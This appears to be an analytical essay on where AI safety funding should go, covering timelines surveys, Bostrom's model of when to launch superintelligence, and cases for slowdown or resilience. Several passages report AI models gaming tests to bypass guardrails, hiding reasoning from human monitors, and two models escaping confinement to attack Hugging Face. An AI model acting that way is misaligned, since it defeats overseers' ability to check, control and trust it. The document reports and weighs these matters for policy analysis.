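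That example assumes the other donors will give the money, and give it to similar work. But if they do, high returns are a poor reason to wait, because the other donors earn them too. MacAskill and Davidson list crowding by new money among their doubts. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well at scale may depend on trying things one after another in the real world, which AI labour can't speed up.

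A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* traces the dispute to how much good futures differ in value. MacAskill's own estimates support this, since he gives a future without takeover only 0.04 to 0.07 of the value of the best achievable one. On his view, most of the possible gain therefore comes from improving the future after humanity has avoided takeover. Money saved for that purpose may keep its value through an intelligence explosion, but money saved for alignment research may not, because AI could take over before anyone spends it. His case for saving is therefore weaker for an alignment budget than for philanthropy as a whole.

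A funder who wants to pay for AI labour can also start now. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* calls for projects that could each spend $100 million or more on AI labour, and for funders to put $1 billion to $50 billion a year into AI safety over the next two to three years. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that even an unfinished research programme can give future AI researchers a direction that people have chosen, so spending some money on human research now would make the money saved for AI labour more useful.

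### The 2027 case after METR's investigation

Taylor and MacAskill published their note 23 months before the end of 2027. The best evidence since then on whether AI could automate its own development by that date comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez's plain-language account of the findings, reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

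Several observers now take more seriously the possibility of much faster AI progress by 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano said he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two.

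Doubling the pace of research is still some way from automating it fully. Human researchers at Anthropic still direct the work, and the estimate covers abilities that are easy to measure. The naive extrapolation also assumes that each speed-up will produce another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no major bottleneck that would prevent this, but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning because parts of it are redacted. Even OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment is March 2028, just after Forethought's first date.

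Even if progress is getting faster, today's models may not yet be catastrophically dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang do not.

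The new evidence makes the 2027 case more likely, but it doesn't make money more useful in that case. By early December 2026, less than 13 months of that period remained, so funders had less time to spend money usefully. A foundation that now takes 2027 more seriously has a stronger reason to make quick grants to teams that can use them within months, but little reason to rush the rest of its endowment into institutes that would still be hiring at the end of 2027.

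## The case for putting other work first

Some people who take the danger from advanced AI seriously would still give the next dollar to something other than alignment research. Some of them would spend it on slowing AI companies down, because they doubt that research can catch up while capabilities grow this fast. Others would spend it on better institutions and on society's ability to withstand harm, because they expect powerful models to spread whether or not anyone has aligned them.

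### Slowing down first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that spent years on alignment research and now argues for a halt to advanced AI development. Its researcher Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the reason is that nobody knows how to safely build AI far smarter than people, and building it with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they do seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

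The argument about pace is that alignment researchers mostly study existing models, so by the time they have found a flaw and devised and tested a remedy, a company may have trained a successor that can get round it. If AI takes over AI research, new models will arrive even faster. More money for alignment then closes the gap only if it speeds up safety work at least as much as automation speeds up everything else. In its report on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) included the view of another researcher, Marks, that developers can push models towards behaving better but have no dependable way to align them.

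Staff at the leading companies have described the same gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the view that AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries from her report for Axios. The first is that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to game them and bypass its guardrails. The second is that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning, or give explanations that seem designed to satisfy human monitors.

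The worry about hidden reasoning supports the argument about pace most directly. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the easiest ways to check on it, and if more of it is hidden in better models, the method becomes weaker as the need for it grows. But Mills' sources disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted training halted, while others thought the problem could be fixed, which is a reason to fund the people trying to fix it. Two dozen sources are also too few to show how common either opinion is at companies with thousands of staff.

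Few of those who want a slowdown have agreed on how long it should last. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to be ready. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* lists Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist among the signatories.

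The petition, which reports often describe as a call to slow down, makes a narrower request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which it says the world lacks (Fortune, 2026). A foundation that put slowing down first would therefore still have technical AI research to fund, such as ways for one country to check that another has stopped a large training run. An alignment budget would normally leave this work out because it isn't alignment research.

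### How many researchers want a slowdown

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey appears to be the October 2026 Cybernews poll, whose 103 respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. When asked how fast companies should develop the most advanced systems, 39.2% of respondents favoured slowing down, 15.7% a temporary suspension and 25.5% keeping the present pace, according to Playtech.

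Those percentages are consistent with 102 answers, of which 40 were for slowing and 16 for suspending, or 54.9% together. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from the whole field, a sample this small would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Playtech itself says the poll doesn't represent a consensus of the field.

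When asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of the same respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and only 20.4% (21 people) chose misaligned AI. Even if all 21 wanted a slowdown or suspension, at least 35 of the 56 who wanted one were more worried about something else. The poll therefore gives some support to slowing down, but little to the claim that alignment research can't keep up. Most respondents also weren't pessimistic overall. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the end.

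Older and larger surveys show less agreement. A University College London survey of about 4,260 researchers found that four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% favoured it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown, so these figures may overstate support for one. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but 70% wanted society to prioritise safety research more. On that evidence, safety research has much broader support among AI researchers than delay does. Opinion may have changed since then, because the incidents that alarmed the companies' own staff happened in 2026.

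In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). That makes a slowdown more politically feasible, but the poll also found widespread concern about jobs, and a policy that protects jobs might do nothing about misaligned AI.

### Objections to a slowdown

Many of the people now calling for AI development to slow down run the companies that would have to do it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves. Sceptics see a commercial motive. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. In a slowdown, developers would save billions in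 training costs and sell the models they already have, while new rules might hold back cheaper rivals.

This is a good reason to look closely at who writes the rules, though it doesn't show that the danger is invented. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price on the day Mills' report came out. One morning's trading proves little, but alarm about unreleased models isn't obviously good for business. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the risk of an AI takeover. He sees centralised control of AI as the greater danger, because AI will shape most of the information people see. On his view, a slowdown run by a few governments and companies could bring about that control.

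A slowdown might also slow only those who agree to it. Minyang Jiang, a business executive, told PYMNTS that a company that pulled back would lose ground to competitors that kept going. President Trump has stressed winning the race with China, and has preferred voluntary testing before release to an industry-wide requirement. The US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders. So a government can delay a model's release, but it would be much harder to stop companies in several countries from training one, as MIRI wants.

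### Why research and delay help each other

People who favour research can accept a slowdown and still argue that research is needed, because a pause makes AI safer mainly through what people do during it. If nobody does safety work in a one-year pause, the companies resume a year later with nearly the same risk.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A one-year pause then lowers the chance to 18%. If more funding had doubled the rate of progress, the same pause would lower it to 16%. The extra funding doubles the benefit of the pause, and it also achieves more because researchers have another year to work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* makes a similar point about a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to stop capabilities work if enough others promise too. If enough people signed and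 the halt took effect, safety researchers would have time to make progress.

A successful delay would also change which research is worth funding. In the earlier example, Ruth gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and preferred monitoring tools, which scored 4.0 units, to doctoral training, which scored 3.5. Suppose a treaty moved that 25% into the years 2031 to 2040. The monitoring tools would then score 2.5 and the doctoral training 5.0, so Ruth should fund the training instead. A foundation that thinks a long pause is likely should therefore put more of its alignment money into slow work.

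A pause and alignment research can make each other more valuable, but that doesn't settle where the next dollar should go, because one may be far easier to buy than the other. A grant for campaigning may raise the chance of a pause by a thousandth or not at all, and may lower it if the campaign makes safety a partisan issue. Estimates of how much a grant speeds up research are nearly as uncertain. The complementarity does count against spending everything on one of them, especially for a foundation large enough to affect both.

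### Bostrom on how long to wait

In a working paper, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He argues that Russian roulette is a misleading comparison because nobody has the safe option of not playing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure or reverse.

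His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 more years to live. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

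This holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, with m₀ and m₁ as the yearly chance of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ as the quality of life before and after, launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and left its quality unchanged, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

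The choice of when to launch is more useful to a funder than the choice between now and never. Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time, so that waiting makes the launch safer while people go on dying of other causes. Another year of waiting pays as long as it lowers the AI risk by more than enough to make up for the deaths in that year. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, the yearly chance of death is about 2.5%. A simplified version of his model, starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe, gives these results:

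| How much of the remaining risk safety work removes each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | About 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | About 3% |

The best wait before launching superintelligence is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk, so it is better to launch at once. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with best delays usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. The best wait is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future or are averse to gambling with the life they already have, and shorter for people who expect life after superintelligence to be much better.

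A row in this table supports alignment research as much as it supports a pause. If funding could raise the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50%, the wait would be five years shorter and the risk about a sixth as large.

#### The restriction to people alive now

The paper deliberately counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations to later work. That choice makes waiting look worse. For someone who also counts possible future people, most deaths from old age don't threaten the long future, and the main harm of a delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance were 0.1% a year, the best wait in the middle row would rise from about 9 years to about 38. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this wider view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

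Foundations that fund alignment often care a great deal about future generations, so they shouldn't take the paper's short delays as advice for pursuing their own goals. A government that answers to living voters, many of them old or ill, has more reason to take that advice. A foundation and a government might therefore disagree about a treaty even if they agreed on every forecast.

#### Where to put the pause

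Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how far their findings will apply to AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then delay full deployment by months to a few years. This conflicts with proposals to slow development now, since he thinks a delay at this stage would help safety work less than one after AGI.

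The plan assumes a company can hold a dangerous system safely while people study it, which events in 2026 give some reason to doubt. During internal testing, two OpenAI models broke out of their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Responding to Mills' report, an Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If the system is most dangerous before release, the pause exposes people to the risk it is meant to reduce, and an earlier slowdown looks better.

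Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". In his model, a pause with no safety work brings the harms of waiting without making AGI safer. The period around AGI might also be unusually dangerous, for instance because near-AGI systems make it easier to build bioweapons, and a long pause would prolong it. He adds that safety tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions. A foundation could therefore usefully fund good tests and advance plans for what happens when a model fails them.

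### Putting institutions and resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they disagree with people who want a slowdown. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part.

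Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's harshest critics in the same corner, because those critics rely on slowing capabilities as the main protection. In the opposite corner are people who want to fit AI to existing professions and rules and often try to limit its use. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, based on that view.

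Narayanan and Kapoor use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Faster discovery by itself would mostly lengthen the queue for trials. To get more cures, somebody has to work out which trials could be shorter, whether computer simulation can replace some of the testing, and how regulators should judge the results. Similarly, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor made the longer case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The paper counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

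The case for resilience also depends on the claim that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they do, aligning one company's models won't protect anyone from other models, or from a person who uses an obedient model to do harm. Patching hospital computers or detecting a new virus early helps no matter who is behind the attack. The value of these defences also depends less on a forecast, because good backups help a hospital whether AI agents or ordinary criminals attack it.

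I find the argument about obstacles stronger for AI's benefits than for its harms.

A company that wants to use AI well has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, but an attacker doesn't. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so without any customer having to reorganise first. Slow adoption may still limit the damage by keeping AI away from power grids and weapons for longer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they oppose preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

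How much resilience helps also depends on how capable the most dangerous systems become. Better security can stop many attacks by people using today's models. It would do much less against a system that could out-plan defenders everywhere at once, which is the case MIRI worries about. A funder who thinks most of the danger comes from such a system should expect less from resilience than one who worries mainly about a long series of damaging attacks.

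Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected of the defences. That claim is hard to check, because governments and companies already spend heavily on computer security and public health for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. It also depends on how much foundations give to resilience. A funder has to find a gap that existing spending misses.

Institutions do seem to be falling behind. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected its governance to be fragmented. The experts think the problem is large, but they may also think it is hard to solve. Their answers also make an international slowdown look less likely, since it would need more coordination than most of them expect.

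### How experts rank the risks

The broadest recent evidence on rival priorities comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, published in June 2026. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. Over three rounds in late 2025, they used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see how others reasoned, and then revise their answers.

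The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts put 18 of the risks above 10%, according to the trade magazine IDM. They then made the same estimates on the assumption that society adopts cost-effective mitigations. Every estimate fell, but five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

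| Risk | Share of experts naming it in their top three | Among the five most severe | Above 10% after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | No | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | No | No |

The remaining most severe risks were competitive dynamics and false information. The remaining risks above 10% after mitigation were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

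The experts didn't agree closely on what matters most. If each had picked three of the 24 risks at random, every risk would have appeared in about 12.5% of the lists, and even the leading one appeared in only about twice that share. Still, the results fit the second view better than they fit a budget devoted to alignment. People can use AI that does exactly what they ask to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or concentrate power. Alignment research helps with some of this, for instance by making models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, but it can't stop a government or company from using an obedient system to take control. The study also argues that technical fixes alone won't be enough, and calls for regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency.

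The definition of catastrophe limits what the ranking can show. The study counts both human extinction and a $100 billion loss, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, as catastrophes. Advocates of alignment research mostly worry about the extreme end. A cyberattack could easily be more likely than an AI takeover to pass the threshold, even if the takeover accounted for most of the expected harm. The study also stops at 2030, so it leaves out the later years when many experts expect the most capable systems.

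Funders should also be careful with the list of risks that stayed above 10%. Suppose one mitigation cuts a risk from 14% to 11%, and another, at the same cost, cuts a different risk from 12% to 6%. The first risk stays on the list, but the second mitigation removes twice as much risk. A risk that remains high may need more money or a new approach, or it may be hard to reduce. To choose between risks, a foundation needs to know how far each one falls per dollar.

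### Disagreement about dates and about what works

To separate the two, suppose everyone learned that AGI would arrive in 2032. Scher would still think that present methods can't safely produce anything much smarter than people. Kapoor and colleagues would still expect hospitals and courts to need years to adapt, because they already assume fast progress in capabilities but expect the effects on society to come late. Bostrom's advice would still depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and on whether future generations count.

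If superintelligence were coming in 2050, the case for a slowdown would weaken most. A plan to delay it until 2040 would add nothing, and researchers would get the extra years without a treaty. The case for resilience would change least, because people can already do harm with existing models. So the timing matters, particularly to anyone deciding whether to fund a slowdown now, but people would still disagree about much of this even if they knew the date.

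Evidence about what works would have to come from elsewhere, and a foundation could pay for some of it. It could fund a team to take the monitoring methods that worked on last year's models, apply them unchanged to this year's, and publish how many acts of sabotage they now miss. If the methods kept working over several generations of models, the claim that research can't keep pace would look much weaker. If they kept failing, the foundation would have a good reason to move money towards slowing development, even if it expected AGI to arrive late. It could also test resilience by hiring attackers to try to break into hospitals that had received its grants, and comparable ones that had not, using the latest models.

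## What experts say about dates, and why their answers differ

Surveys and forecasts published in 2026 give median dates for advanced AI ranging from 2027 to 2098. The forecasters were answering different questions about different milestones, so much of this range would remain even if they all agreed about how AI will develop.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. In the first two rounds it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has invited authors from six venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so widening the pool probably didn't move the dates. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio. For that round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing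 people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median date for HLMI | Median date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, where Grace and colleagues give 2060, so its 2042 may also be a year out.

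The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024. Respondents put an even chance of HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The FAOL date first moved later and then much earlier. Even the newest of these answers are two years old and predate the fast progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would answer today.

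### Every task or every occupation

The definitions, read literally, imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but respondents in all four rounds put it more than fifty years later. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views about AI, and the gap must come mostly from the questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor to economics, because full automation requires deployment as well as capability. This misreads the survey, since AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, although some respondents may have misread it in the same way.

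Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the set-up. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then do the same for an occupation they thought would be among the last. That exercise leaves them with a hard case in mind, such as midwifery, when they reach the FAOL question. Respondents who read "every task" in the HLMI question may picture a very capable machine without considering such jobs.

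Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from the 2023 round. Before any processing, the median answers were:

| What respondents had to give | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
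| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts affects early dates as well as remote ones, which matters to a funder concerned mainly with early arrival. In the pooled 2023 results, HLMI reaches a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037, or 4 and 14 years after 2023. They reach a 50% chance after 24 and 93 years, so FAOL is roughly four times as far away at both points. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance within ten years was 18% for HLMI and 6% for FAOL. In the earlier example of a funder deciding whether to spend now or wait, spending now was better once the chance of early arrival passed about 9%, so the HLMI average favors spending now and the FAOL average favors waiting.

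Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years, which is close to the HLMI answer and far from the FAOL one. But each response covers a single area, and machines can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, so the figure for a typical area is bound to be too early for AI as a whole.

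### Asking for a year or for a probability

The half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities expected HLMI much sooner than the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's pooled answers reach a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

The difference also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting didn't create it. The median respondent in one half put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median in the other half gave 50% to a date 40 years away. A 10% chance was five years away in one half and ten in the other.

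The form of the question also affects forecasts of milestones that are much easier to picture. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be fully automated by 2043. Among people who gave years, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues found the effect in 2016, 2022 and 2023 but do not explain it. The years on the form may act as a hint. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take those as the sensible range and spread their probability across it, while a respondent who has to say when the chance will reach 10% may pick a small round number of years. A funder who asks an adviser "When will this be 50% likely?" may hear a date half as far off as the date implied by the answer to "How likely is this by 2045?", so it's worth asking both.

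Despite the problem, the forecasts still shifted towards earlier dates. Even the more cautious half in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years from the whole 2022 sample.

### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three. Adamczewski found some poor fits, including one where the respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He replaced the gamma with flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, and the pooled result hardly changed.

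The choice of pooling method matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 1%, 5% and 64%. Their average, which AI Impacts would use, is 14%, and their median is 1%. The real answers for 2040 and 2060 were lopsided in the same way, with most respondents giving FAOL a very low chance and a few giving it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty.

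Adamczewski uses the median instead. He also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, since he regards them as two wordings of one question. His figures for the 2023 round compare as follows:

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

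His recalculated median for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one, a trivial difference on a curve this flat.

In the experts' forecasts, the chance of HLMI takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, or about half a percentage point a year. A five-point shift in opinion can therefore move the median date by a decade, which helps explain why the headline dates vary so much. Forecasts for nearer milestones are steadier. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the date by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of doing a task moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

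The choice between the average and the median depends on what a funder believes about the respondents. If the funder thinks each is equally likely to be right, they should average the probabilities, because the result is their own probability of the event. In the example of five researchers, using the median ignores the one-in-five chance that the person who said 64% is right. If the funder thinks the extreme answers are mostly careless, the median gives better protection against them. Adamczewski has very low confidence that his choice of the median is an improvement.

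Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to very small probabilities. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold change in one forecaster's answer barely changes the average. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0% for the same pairs. It fails on this survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the result zero, unless someone else answered 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

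Adamczewski merges HLMI and FAOL partly because of how people use the results. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date. A merged date would stop people from picking the one they like. But averaging the two is a compromise, and a funder can't use it to determine which date is better. The FAOL date is better if HLMI respondents overlooked the hard cases, and worse if FAOL respondents dwelt on them too much.

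His most useful change is probably to show how far apart the respondents are. For automation by 2048, the middle half of individual forecasts ran from a 1% to a 60% chance. The narrow 95% band on AI Impacts' own chart shows how much the average might have moved with a different sample of researchers, not how closely the respondents agreed.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent forecasts. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and ran the eighth wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

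For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform, taking 2025 performance as the standard.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

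A footnote in the same write-up describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version requires a higher level of skill but apparently requires the system to cover less of the work. The institute gives the two-part version alongside its results.

Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2047.

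The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying through gives rough overall figures:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The multiplication is approximate because the institute publishes the median of each answer separately, and the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Take three hypothetical panellists:

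| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if it happens | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Panellist B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Panellist C | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the median of the three overall chances is 10%, and their average is 25%. To get the true figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before pooling them. Until then, the 20% for 2039 is only a rough guide for funders.

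#### A misreported question

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each was the closest match. The average expert's answer was 23% for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer, and 28% for the slow one. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported these figures as the average expert's probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

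The share of panellists an expert expects to choose a scenario differs from the probability she gives that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 25% if she expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another might answer 25% because he sees a one-in-four chance that everyone will call it rapid. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from these answers. The institute's report originally gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute changed it to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

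The AGI question in wave 8 yields the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that a system qualifies as AGI. People could argue for years about whether a system qualifies, so the dates may be later than when the panellists expect the technology itself to arrive.

### The AI Futures Project during 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its members' forecasts several times a year. Most of its milestones describe AI doing an AI company's own work. For example, the automated coder milestone is reached when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

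In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, their medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

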